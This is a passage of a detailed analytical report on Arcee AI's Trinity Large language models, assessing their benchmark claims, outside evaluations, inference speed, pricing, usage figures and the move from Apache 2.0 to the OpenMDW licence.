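Preview's one clear win is also doubtful, for another reason. Post-training usually raises a model's MMLU score. Trinity's rose from 82.6 to 87.2, and *GLM-4.5* reports 86.1 for Z.ai's base model and 90.0 for the finished one. Yet Arcee lists 85.5 for the instruct version of Maverick, almost the same as the 85.2 in Z.ai's table for Maverick's base model. Arcee may have used a base-model score by mistake, which would mean it compared a post-trained Preview with a Maverick that had no post-training.

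Maverick's scores may be too high. Arcee does not say whether it measured them itself or took them from Meta. If they came from Meta, the specialised versions of Llama 4 that VentureBeat reported may have inflated them. In that case, Preview's losses to Maverick would be smaller than they look.

Arcee's phrase "roughly in line" is a fair description, though Preview was probably slightly behind on difficult questions. TechCrunch's *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch* states in its headline that the aim was to "best Meta's Llama", but these four scores do not show that Arcee did so. The article describes the comparisons with Maverick and GLM-4.5 as tests of base models, but the scores in this table are for Preview, which had already received some post-training.

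The choice of rivals also made Trinity look better. The newer of the two, GLM-4.5, was already six months old when Arcee released Trinity. Raschka reports that MiniMax M2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Ant Group's trillion-parameter Ling 2.5 came out within the next three weeks, so customers choosing a model in late February 2026 had newer options.

Z.ai's finished GLM-4.5, in reasoning mode, scored well above Preview on MMLU-Pro (84.6 to 75.2) and GPQA (79.1 to 63.3). The gap was smaller on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where GLM-4.5 scored 26.4 and Preview 23.9. So in January, "compares well with GLM-4.5" was true only of Trinity Large's base model.

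### The reasoning model

Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking on 1 April 2026, after two more months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It used 1,152 Nvidia H100 chips, an older type than the B300, for post-training. The company aimed for a cheap model that could run as an agent for long periods, use tools reliably and follow instructions. It wrote that, with its money and time, it had not expected to produce the best open coding model.

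A customer's software must send the model its earlier reasoning again at each new step of a task. Arcee AI warns that if the software deletes this reasoning, the model may lose track of complex tasks and produce tool calls that the software can't read. Many chat programs delete old reasoning to save space, so a customer could easily get worse results than the published scores suggest.

Arcee compared the model with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 and three Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Several of the tests are new here:

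- Tau2 puts the model in the role of a customer-service agent. It must follow company rules and use a booking or account system while another model plays the customer.
- PinchBench, from the coding-tool company Kilo, covers everyday jobs for a personal agent.
- BFCL tests whether a model calls the right software function with the right inputs.
- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, which the model has to fix by changing the code.
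- IFBench tests obedience to precise instructions about the form of an answer.

| Test | Trinity Thinking | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 | Trinity's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Airline | 88.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 1 |
| PinchBench | 91.9 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 96.3 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 96.3 | 2, tied |
| Tau2-Telecom | 94.7 | 92.1 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.9 | 3 |
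| BFCL v4 | 70.1 | 77.0 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.4 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.3 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.2 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 5 |
| IFBench | 52.3 | 53.1 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 5 |

The Decoder read the results as strong on agent tasks and behind on general reasoning, which is broadly right and reflects Arcee's priorities. But the model's first place on Tau2-Airline is less secure than its last places on other benchmarks, because Tau2-Airline has only 50 tasks. Its six-point lead over Opus 4.6 amounts to three tasks, or 0.8 standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Trinity is last, 7.6 points behind the next model, which amounts to 38 problems, or about 2.6 standard errors.

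The SWE-bench row is also the fairest comparison in the table. A model works on these problems through a separate program that shows it files and runs its commands, and a better program can raise the score. Arcee says all five models used the same one, mini-swe-agent-v2. *GLM-5* reports that Z.ai tests its own model with a different program, OpenHands, and specially written instructions. For the other eight tests, Arcee doesn't say whether it tested the rival models itself or copied their developers' figures.

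This matters particularly for Tau2, where the score depends partly on how the simulated customer behaves. For an earlier version of the test, *GLM-4.5* describes an "optimized user simulator" with instructions that Z.ai wrote itself. These instructions tell the customer, for example, not to end the conversation before explaining everything it wants. An agent will probably solve more tasks if the customer is more cooperative.

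Trinity's most surprising weakness is on IFBench, because Arcee had made instruction-following one of its aims. VentureBeat noted that Trinity scored almost the same as Opus 4.6 and concluded that Arcee had fixed Preview's problems with instructions. But Opus 4.6 is weak on this test, and VentureBeat left out the three Chinese models, which score 18 to 23 points higher than Trinity. Trinity may well follow instructions better than Preview did, but Arcee published no IFBench score for Preview.

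The model card's highlights are less reliable than its table. Arcee AI calls its 94.7% on Tau2 state-of-the-art, but that is its score on Tau2-Telecom, where GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored higher. It also claims 98.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, but the table doesn't include that benchmark. The only 98.2 in the table is GLM-5's score on Tau2-Telecom, so the highlight may be a copying error.

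In the release post, Arcee AI called Thinking "the strongest open model ever released outside of China" in many respects. The table can't support that claim because it includes no other open model from outside China. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was already available, and Google released its open Gemma 4 models at about the same time.

### January to April

In January, Atkins gave Interconnects three scores for the unfinished reasoning model. Comparing them with the later scores shows roughly what the extra training achieved. The table also includes Preview and the finished GLM-4.5 for reference.

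| Test | Preview, January 2026 | Reasoning model in progress, January | Thinking, April | GLM-4.5, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.0 | mid-80s | 96.3 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.3 | 75 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.2 | 82 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | 63.2 | 64.2 |

The reasoning model already scored far higher than Preview in January, although both came from the same base model. Most of the difference is in mathematics. However, a reasoning model uses many more tokens for each answer.

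After January, the AIME score rose by about ten points, but the GPQA Diamond score rose by only 1.3, or fewer than three questions. Competition mathematics takes careful work over many steps, which reinforcement learning can teach because software can check the answers. Hard science questions also depend on what the model learned in pre-training, which may be why further post-training improved that score less. The two months may have brought larger gains in agent work, Arcee's main goal, but Atkins gave no January scores for it.

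By April, Arcee had nearly caught up with the finished GLM-4.5, using a model with well under half as many active parameters. Trinity Large Thinking scored lower on all three tests that both companies report, by 2.8 points on GPQA, 1.2 on MMLU-Pro and 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified. Chance could easily produce the GPQA and SWE-bench gaps, but not the MMLU-Pro gap. The two companies also used different programs for SWE-bench.

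Arcee reached its target about eight months after GLM-4.5 came out, but by then Z.ai had released a stronger model, GLM-5. In Arcee's own tests, GLM-5 beat Trinity by 9.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. *GLM-5* reports that the new base model scored 34.4 on a version of LiveCodeBench for base models, up from 28.1 for GLM-4.5 Base.

### How much weight a developer's own scores can bear

A developer chooses which tests to publish, which version of the model to run and how to word the questions. Arcee's scores are more believable than some because many are unflattering. In one table Arcee published, its new model comes last on three of nine tests.

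The most reliable comparison is between TrueBase and Base. Arcee tested both with the same software and mostly the same settings, and published the details of each test. It also published the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat those tests. Its documents give much less detail for Preview and Thinking. They don't state how many attempts each score averages, for instance, while *GLM-4.5* reports 32 for AIME and 8 for GPQA, and Z.ai has published its testing code.

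Test questions may also have been in the training data. The AIME 2025 problems were public for almost a year before Preview's release, and many of the other tests are years older. Sirovatka and colleagues describe no search for test questions in the corpus. Rephrased text would make such a search harder, because a rewritten question wouldn't match the original word for word. Nothing suggests that Arcee trained on the tests deliberately, and Preview's low AIME score of 24% suggests it had not memorised the answers. To reduce the risk of contamination in its own testing, Z.ai wrote new logic problems unlike those on the internet and had people grade the answers.

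In January, Arcee AI served Preview with 8-bit parameters and a context window of 128K tokens, but it doesn't say whether the published scores came from that version. Using 8-bit parameters usually has little effect on scores, but some of the score gaps in these comparisons are also small.

By April 2026, leading models had little room left to improve on several of the tests. Opus 4.6 scored 99.8 on AIME 2025 in Arcee's table, and both it and Kimi K2.5 scored in the high eighties on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The finished GLM-4.5 had already reached 98.2 on MATH500 in July 2025. Any leading model is now expected to score high on these tests, so they no longer show which models are best.

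Researchers increasingly compare the leading models by indexes that combine many tests, or by how long a task the models can finish. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open, and that the best open model was three points behind the leader. It also reports that closed models could handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and estimates that open models reach the same length about four months later. None of the nine tests in Arcee's April table was designed around tasks that long.

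## Outside tests, speed and use

Artificial Analysis, which publishes the Intelligence Index, runs its own tests instead of copying developers' scores. The only Arcee model it lists is Trinity-Large-Thinking, which has 11 points on Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI*, a page with data from late September 2026. In mid-May the model had 31.9, according to Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026), a model directory that reproduces Artificial Analysis' figures.

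The score almost certainly fell because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the index's tests with harder ones. The model scored 11 points on version 4.3.2, which combines ten evaluations, including office work carried out by agents, programming in a terminal, research-level physics and reasoning over long documents. None of the ten is among the nine benchmarks in Arcee's April table. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* describes a later version, 5.0, with nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

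Scores from different versions can't be compared directly. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, a paper from October 2026, lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 60 points, while Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, lists it at 48.6 using September data.

| Model | Total parameters | Index score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | not published | 62 | *Dynamic LLM Routers* |
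| GLM-5.3 | – | 60 | *Dynamic LLM Routers* |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 48.6 | Interconnects |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 46.2 | Interconnects |
| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B | 375 billion | 37.8 | Interconnects |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 30 billion | 16.5 | Interconnects |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 398 billion | 11 | Artificial Analysis |

Whichever version matches Trinity's, the model was far behind by autumn. It trailed GLM-5.3 by between 38 and 49 points. K2-Horizon, an open model of about the same size, had more than three times Trinity's score, and IBM's Granite-4.2-30B probably beat it with less than a tenth of the parameters. These rivals in Interconnects' list all came out in August or September, about five months after Thinking.

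The gap was smaller in the spring. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index when it was introduced, with 51 points. If Thinking's 31.9 from May belongs to that version, it had a little over 60% of GPT-5.2's score. By September, it had less than a quarter of GLM-5.3's score.

In the May figures, Design for Online lists 75.2% for Thinking on GPQA Diamond, probably also from Artificial Analysis. Arcee reported 76.3%, a difference of about two questions. The sub-scores, 56.4 for agent work and 27.2 for coding, fit Arcee's description of a model built mainly for agents.

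None of these outside rankings supports Arcee's claim that Thinking was the strongest open model from outside China. Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI releases Trinity-Large-Thinking* noted at the time that the claim seemed to rest on Arcee's own scores.

### Preview as a doctor

The most detailed outside test of Preview comes from medicine. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of serious blood disease. The models had to request facts one item at a time, such as a blood count, a biopsy or a genetic result, whereas most medical benchmarks give the model all the facts.

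Each case has three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the choice of long-term treatment. At the end of each round, the model gives a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini grade the answers by majority vote, and the researchers checked the grading against a haematologist's. The overall score is the average of the three parts.

| Model | Rank | Overall | Diagnosis | Alternatives | Treatment |
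|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 68.1 | 84.2 | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 2 | 66.3 | 72.5 | 61.4 | 65.0 |
| GLM 5 | 14 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 45.8 | 59.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19 | 56.4 | 71.7 | 40.6 | 56.9 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 24 | 51.1 | 54.2 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| GLM 4.7 | 25 | 50.3 | 65.8 | 31.8 | 53.2 |
| Trinity Large Preview | 28 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 32.4 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 40.2 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 43.1 |

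Preview came 28th, 21 points behind the best closed model and 19 behind the best open one. Light post-training is a more likely cause than its small number of active parameters, because MiniMax M2.1 came second with only 10 billion active. Unlike most of the models above it, Preview does not reason before answering. It ranked seventh among the nine models that showed no reasoning, though at least one of them, Grok 4, reasons without showing it.

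Z.ai built GLM 4.7 on the GLM-4.5 base, which Arcee had chosen as its target. GLM 4.7 had far more post-training than Preview but scored only 3.4 points higher, a difference that chance could explain. Scores in a single round had a standard deviation of about 19 points across models and cases, so an average over 20 cases could have a standard error of up to four points.

Preview made 7.9, 4.4 and 1.5 requests in the three rounds, close to the averages of 7.5, 4.2 and 1.8 for all models, so too few requests don't explain its failures. The test ends a case after too many invalid requests, and Preview, GPT-5 Mini and MiniMax M2.5 each completed only 18 cases. In those 18, Preview's diagnosis was fully correct six times in the first round and five times in the last. Four of the six answers that were fully correct in the first round lost full marks when later rounds required a more exact diagnosis,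 which was also common among the other models.

### Smaller and weaker tests

NC-Bench's *arcee-ai* gives Preview an overall score of 73.3% and Trinity Mini 70.9%. Preview's lead is small for a model with 15 times as many parameters, although only Mini reasoned before answering.

| Category | Preview | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 93.4 | 97.2 |
| Creative writing | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Language | 78.4 | 70.6 |
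| Utility | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Text editing | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Following rules | 38.5 | 23.6 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 76.5 | 91.1 |

Preview scored lowest on following rules, which fits VentureBeat's report that early users found it unreliable on multi-step instructions. It also scored lower than Mini on avoiding hallucination, or inventing facts, which is more worrying for anyone who had planned to replace Mini with it. But the site is one small benchmark, and a few unlucky questions could move a category's score by several points.

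MEO Advisors, a consultancy, ranked Thinking last of 22 models in June 2026, with 21.1% on the firm's own set of 151 questions. This result is weak evidence of the model's ability. The page lists 26 correct answers, which would be 17.2%, and a score of 0% in logic, mathematics and computer science. A model with Thinking's GPQA score is unlikely to miss every question in those subjects unless the test setup cut its reasoning short or failed to extract its answers.

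In *Think Twice* (2026), another developer's report on small base models, Trinity Nano ranked twelfth of 14 rival models by average score on short texts. It beat LFM2.5-8B-A1B and OLMoE, which also use about 1 billion parameters per token.

### Who runs PinchBench

Arcee's best-known agent result is second place on PinchBench, 1.4 points behind Opus 4.6. PinchBench tests models in OpenClaw, a personal agent program, and a typical task is turning a plain-language request into a calendar entry. According to Kilo's post *PinchBench v2*, the benchmark began as a side project of Brendan O'Leary, who works in developer relations at Kilo, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shown it in a keynote.

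Kilo sells KiloClaw, a service for running such agents, and PinchBench's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* says the company built the benchmark to help its users choose among the more than 500 models it offers. Kilo therefore has a commercial reason to promote cheap, capable models in general, but not to favor a particular developer.

The only visible link between Arcee and Kilo Code, which owns PinchBench, is a launch notice on Product Hunt's page *Trinity Large Thinking by Arcee*. The notice, posted under the name Kilo Code, gave the model's PinchBench rank and called it about 96% cheaper than Opus 4.6. Neither company seems to have announced a partnership, but the post promotes the model, so PinchBench is a less independent source than Artificial Analysis.

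The benchmark's small size matters more than who owns it. Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw* describes 23 tasks, some graded by software and some by another model. Each task is worth about 4.3 percentage points, so the gap between Trinity and Opus 4.6 is about a third of one task. Results also vary between runs; Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 100% in its best run but averaged 91.0%. Arcee does not say whether Trinity's 91.9% is from its best run or an average.

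Kilo later expanded the benchmark to 148 tasks. Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* says the leaderboard now also shows how much each model's results vary. A ranking on the expanded benchmark would be much better evidence than the one Arcee cites.

### Safety testing

Arcee has published no safety evaluation of Trinity Large. The evaluation chapter by Sirovatka and colleagues covers capabilities and speed. Arcee's model cards for Preview and Thinking report no tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, how easily users can get around its refusals, or how much it could help with an attack.

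There also seems to be no published outside test of these things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 192 models on several safety benchmarks, but the only Arcee model among them is Trinity Mini. Mini's behaviour is poor evidence about Large because the two had different post-training.

The gap matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that anyone who holds the weights can undo safety training, fine-tune the model for harmful work or remove code meant to block it. A developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A test of whether Thinking refuses harmful requests would therefore describe only the unmodified model. It would be more useful to know what the model can help with after someone has trained the refusals away. TrueBase and Base are already available without any safety training.

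Trinity Large probably adds little danger, because much stronger open models were available throughout 2026. There are no published figures for how often it refuses reasonable requests or complies with bad ones, so a company that wants to offer the model to customers will have to measure both itself.

### Is it two to three times as fast?

Arcee claimed in its release post that Trinity Large generates text two to three times as fast as models of similar size on the same hardware. Sirovatka and colleagues measured throughput, the total tokens per second across all users, on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. They ran every model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with weights stored at 8 bits per parameter. They chart the results but do not state in the text how many users the test simulated or how long the prompts were.

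To generate a token, the chips have to read the parameters used for that token from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. For a single user, they read 13 billion parameters per token with Trinity Large and 32 billion with GLM-4.5, about 2.5 times as many.

With many users at once, the chips generate one token for each of them in the same step, and different tokens need different experts. If routing were random and even, the share of the routed experts in a layer that at least one of B users needs would be:

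share in use = 1 − (1 − routing fraction)ᴮ

With 64 users, this gives 63% for Trinity Large and 96% for GLM-4.5. The chips then read most of either model at every step, so having few active parameters helps less. They must also read each user's stored keys and values, where Trinity's local attention layers give it an advantage that grows with the length of the text. The table adds the two amounts of data read, with weights stored at 8 bits and keys and values at 16 bits.

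| Load | Trinity Large | GLM-4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, very short text | 13 GB | 32 GB | 2.5 |
| 64 users, very short texts | 255 GB | 339 GB | 1.3 |
| 64 users, 16,384 tokens each | 368 GB | 734 GB | 2.0 |

This estimate leaves out the arithmetic and the traffic between chips, so it is only a rough guide. It makes Arcee's claim believable for a few users or for long texts, but less so for a busy service that answers short questions. Arcee intended Thinking for agents, which usually work with long texts.

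No outside laboratory seems to have repeated the comparison. Artificial Analysis measured about 340 tokens per second for Thinking, which is fast. This is the speed one customer sees from a hosted service, so it depends on the provider's hardware and how many customers share it.

Users wait longer than that speed suggests because the model reasons before it answers. In Artificial Analysis's figures, a 500-token answer takes 8.6 seconds: 1.2 before the first token arrives, 5.9 reasoning and 1.5 writing the answer. At the measured speed, the reasoning is about 2,000 tokens long, four times the length of the answer.

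### Memory and price

The eight H200 chips in Arcee's test have 1,128 GB of memory in total. The 400 GB of 8-bit weights leave roughly 730 GB for users' texts. Based on the cache sizes worked out earlier, that is enough for about 80 texts of 131,072 tokens each. GLM-4.5 would have room for about 15 on the same server.

Few organisations own such a machine, but others can rent or buy one ready for the model. Vultr, a cloud company, lists Thinking with 1,440 GB of memory on Nvidia's B200 chips, enough for the weights at 16 bits. Dell's model catalogue offers it for XE9680 servers with H200 chips. Arcee AI's model card for Preview gives instructions for a version compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. This version still needs at least 200 GB of memory, more than an ordinary workstation has, and compression on this scale usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

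The memory requirement may also explain why no published study seems to have used TrueBase. Academic groups mostly study models that fit on one or a few chips, while a 400-billion-parameter checkpoint needs a whole server to run and several to fine-tune.

Most people who use Trinity Large pay a host by the token instead. The listed prices for Thinking differ a little, by date or by provider:

| Model | Listed by | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
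|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Design for Online | $0.15 | $0.45 |
| Thinking | Product Hunt, at launch | – | $0.90 |
| Thinking | MEO Advisors, June 2026 | $0.22 | $0.85 |
| Thinking | ModelCompare | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The hosted models accept fewer tokens than the 512K context window that Arcee advertises. Design for Online lists Preview with 131,000 tokens, about a quarter of that, and ModelCompare lists Thinking with 262,000, about half.

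Artificial Analysis gives a blended price of $0.17 per million tokens for Thinking. This is lower than any listed input price because 70% of the blend is cached input, which is text the host has already processed and charges less for. The blend suits agents, which resend a growing record of their work at every step, but it would be misleading for someone who asks many unrelated questions.

Thinking's reasoning also adds to its cost, because hosts normally bill it as output. At $0.85 per million tokens, a 500-token answer with 2,000 tokens of reasoning costs about $0.0021. An answer of the same length from Preview would cost about $0.0002, roughly a tenth as much. Both amounts are tiny, but an agent may make hundreds of such calls in a single task.

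### How much people use it

OpenRouter served about 3.4 trillion tokens with Preview in the model's first two months. Hugging Face counted 501 downloads of Preview in the month before July 2026 and 3,978 of Thinking in the month before September. Tokens and downloads measure different things, and neither is a measure of how many people used the models.

OpenRouter's figure covers the text that customers send as well as the text the model writes. Agents inflate it by resending their history. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its history each time. It has produced or read only 100,000 tokens of distinct text, but over the whole task it sends:

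2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens

At that rate, 3.4 trillion tokens would be about 1.3 million tasks, or about 22,000 a day. A few companies with heavily automated software could produce that much traffic.

Preview was also free on OpenRouter during this period, so the total is a poor guide to demand. A developer testing an agent program or processing a million unimportant documents has good reason to pick a free model even if a paid one is better. At the prices later listed for Preview, the same traffic would have cost between $0.5 million, if it had all been input, and $1.5 million, if it had all been output. Many of those users would probably have gone elsewhere rather than pay. A total for Thinking, which was listed as a paid model, would be a much better guide to demand, but neither Arcee nor OpenRouter seems to have published one.

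Even with the free offer, Preview had far less traffic than the most popular open models did later in the year. It averaged about 57 billion tokens a day over two months. In September, Interconnects listed 1.9 trillion a day for Tencent's Hy4 preview and 1.8 trillion for GLM-5.3-Flash.

The download counts, by contrast, understate use. A company can download the weights once and serve thousands of people from that copy, and people who use the model through a host aren't counted. Hy4 preview had only 6,400 downloads in 30 days despite very heavy traffic on OpenRouter. The two totals also leave out downloads of Arcee's compressed versions, which have their own pages. Repeat downloads push the counts the other way, since one user's automated system may fetch the same files many times.

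Preview's 501 downloads are low partly because Thinking had replaced it three months earlier. Thinking's 3,978 are a fairer measure of interest in running the model privately. That is more than the 1,200 K2-Horizon had just after its September release, but far fewer than the 761,400 GLM-5.3-Flash had within weeks of its release. New models attract a burst of downloads, but that is unlikely to explain all of the 190-fold difference between GLM-5.3-Flash and Thinking.

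Arcee wanted to sell to organisations that run models on their own machines, and public counters would miss most of that use. Named customers would be better evidence, but the model cards list only programs that work with the model, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

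## The licence and what is open

Arcee licensed Trinity Large in January 2026 under Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source software licence. Anyone may run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it, sell a service built on it, and pass on the original or an altered version. They don't have to pay Arcee or publish their changes. The licence covers copyright and any patents Arcee holds on the work. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed.

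Meta's licence for Llama 4 is much more restrictive. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Everyone else must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, display the words "Built with Llama" and start the name of any derived model with "Llama". The user limit affects only a handful of very large companies. A more serious restriction is that Meta withholds the rights to its multimodal Llama 4 models, including Maverick, from companies based in the European Union, so a German bank can build on Trinity Large but not on Maverick.

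Trinity's licence gives it no advantage over Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The consultancy IntuitionLabs lists GLM-4.5 among the models under an unmodified Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, and MIT is at least as permissive as Trinity's Apache 2.0.

Arcee first released an earlier model, AFM-4.5B, under its own licence, which was free for small companies but required larger ones to pay. Arcee probably dropped that approach because the customers it most wanted were large organisations. Sirovatka and colleagues write that businesses need clarity about licensing and benefit from models they can own and run themselves. Legal departments already know Apache 2.0, but they would have to study and perhaps negotiate a licence that Arcee wrote. Interconnects notes that Arcee also returned MergeKit, its program for combining models, to an established open-source licence, the LGPL.

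### The move to OpenMDW

Arcee licensed Trinity Large under Apache 2.0 for its first four months. On 28 May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a licence for AI models. MDW stands for model, data and weights. Within days, Arcee moved the whole Trinity family to this licence, including the models it had already released and their compressed versions.

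Arcee AI explains in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that Apache 2.0 works well for code but was never written for weights, configuration files, test materials or data. A developer therefore has to consider each part of a release separately. LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation project, had recommended separate licences for code, for weights and datasets, and for documents. OpenMDW replaces these with one licence. Arcee also wanted a licence that other developers used, and NVIDIA had just announced that it would use OpenMDW for future models in four of its families.

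The Linux Foundation's later request for official approval, *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), contains the full licence and compares it with Apache 2.0. These are the main differences:

| | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | Software | Weights, data, code and documents |
| Rights granted | Copyright and patent | Copyright, patent, database and trade secret |
| Duties when passing the model on | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files, reproduce any NOTICE file of credits | Include the licence and keep notices |
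| What a user loses by suing over the model | Patent rights, after a patent suit | All rights, after a patent or copyright suit |
| Text the model writes | Not mentioned | No restrictions |

Neither licence lets a user trade under Arcee's name. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* confirms that OpenMDW excludes trademarks.

The added rights close a gap, though probably a small one. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. European law also has a database right, which protects the investment in assembling a collection of data, and Apache 2.0 doesn't mention it. A cautious lawyer might worry that permission under copyright and patent law was incomplete. But Arcee was unlikely to sue people over a right the licence had left out, because it had publicly invited them to use the weights.

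The clause on the model's output may have more practical value. Some companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output. Arcee cannot impose that restriction through OpenMDW, so developers may use text generated by Trinity to train any other model.

Both licences do little to address concerns about the training text. They provide the model "as is", with no promise that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. OpenMDW adds that users are solely responsible for clearing any rights others may have in the materials. The new licence also contains no information for compliance officers about what data went into the model.

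### Copies from before the change

Arcee AI's announcement doesn't cover copies that people had already downloaded. Apache 2.0 largely settles the matter, because it grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission. Anyone who obtained the weights under Apache 2.0 can keep using them and pass them on under that licence, even if Arcee changes the licence it offers to new users.

The current model cards for Preview and Thinking list only OpenMDW-1.1, so a company that prefers the Apache terms should keep the Apache licence file and the old model card with its copy of the model.

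### Objections to the new licence

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that decides which licences count as open source, approved Apache 2.0 long ago. It had not approved OpenMDW when Arcee switched licences. Duane O'Brien, the OSI's executive director, writes in its newsletter, *Linux’s 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026), that the OSI encouraged the Linux Foundation to apply for approval. Mike Dolan, a senior vice-president at the foundation, sent the request on 13 August 2026.

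Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat, a former OSI board member, raised the first objection within an hour. In his reply to *For Approval*, Fontana (2026) pointed to the clause that ends a user's rights after a lawsuit. Under Apache 2.0 and similar licences, only patent suits trigger such a clause, and the user loses only patent rights. Under OpenMDW, copyright suits trigger it too, and the user loses all rights under the licence.

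If a programmer using an OpenMDW model discovers that it reproduces her copyrighted code and sues the developer, she loses her rights to the model and to any software that came with it, even if her complaint doesn't involve that software. Fontana considered this especially troubling at a time when many open-source programmers believe that AI developers have misused their work.

Dolan explained that the clause had covered only patent suits in version 1.0, and that corporate legal teams had asked for it to be broadened. Later in the *For Approval* thread, he defended it with the example of SCO, which sued IBM over Linux in 2003. He argued that the clause lets a company like SCO sue, but not keep its licence to the disputed material while suing. He added that if the company won, distribution would end for everyone anyway. The clause does not apply to people who sue only in response to a similar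 suit against them.

Dolan's stronger argument was that the OSI's definition of open source contains nothing about which lawsuits may end a licence, and that the OSI had approved a licence that ended after any intellectual-property claim. Fontana answered that earlier approvals do not bind the OSI. The OSI's rules also let it reject a licence that meets every point of the definition but fails to provide "software freedom". Another participant, Simon Phipps, thought OpenMDW failed that test. Luis Villa, whose message Dolan quotes, complained that nobody at the OSI could say what the test meant.

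As of early December 2026, the OSI does not seem to have announced a decision. The procedure it published in 2021 normally calls for one at the first board meeting at least 60 days after submission, which here means after 12 October, but the OSI can extend the discussion. Delays are not unusual. In *Request for a new license review*, Chestek says the review committee's recommendation on another licence came 85 days after submission, partly because a translation was late.

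The disputed clause will never matter to most users of Trinity Large. It could matter to a publisher or software company that wants to use the model without giving up the option of suing over its training text. Even then, the loss would be smaller than in Fontana's example, because Hugging Face's own library includes code for running the model, licensed under Apache 2.0.

The lack of OSI approval may be the more common inconvenience. Some companies let their engineers use any OSI-approved licence without asking and send all others to their lawyers. Arcee's change made compliance harder for these companies, at least for now, but that should improve if other developers adopt the licence. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), published on the licence's own website, counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers by the end of August.

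### What Arcee has and has not published

OpenMDW applies to whatever a developer chooses to release and doesn't require them to release more, so Arcee's switch to it made no new data or code public. By comparison, Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes a release of the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software needed to make the model.

| Part | Trinity Large | Olmo 3 |
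|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Public | Public |
| Code to run the model | Public | Public |
| Technical report | Public | Public |
| Checkpoints from during pre-training | One, TrueBase | Public |
| Training code | Apparently not public | Public |
| Training data | Not public, though DatologyAI names some sources | Public |
| Data-curation code | Not public | Public |

Some of the gaps are narrower than they look in the table. Sirovatka and colleagues trained the model with a modified version of TorchTitan, a public program, and adapted a public implementation of Muon. They also give the main settings and the equations for their own load-balancing rule. A skilled team could rebuild much of the training software from this, with some guesswork.

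The source datasets DCLM and FineWeb are public, but outsiders cannot determine which pages DatologyAI selected from them. They also cannot reproduce the more than 8 trillion tokens of rewritten text without the models and instructions DatologyAI used. The company has an obvious commercial reason to keep these private.

The OSI's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, has three requirements:

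1. The developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't have to publish the data itself.
2. It must publish the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed the data.
3. It must publish the parameters on terms the OSI has approved.

Trinity Large does not meet the OSI's definition of open-source AI, because the required data description and code are missing. It met the requirement for parameters in January, but since the move to OpenMDW, that depends on whether the OSI approves the licence.

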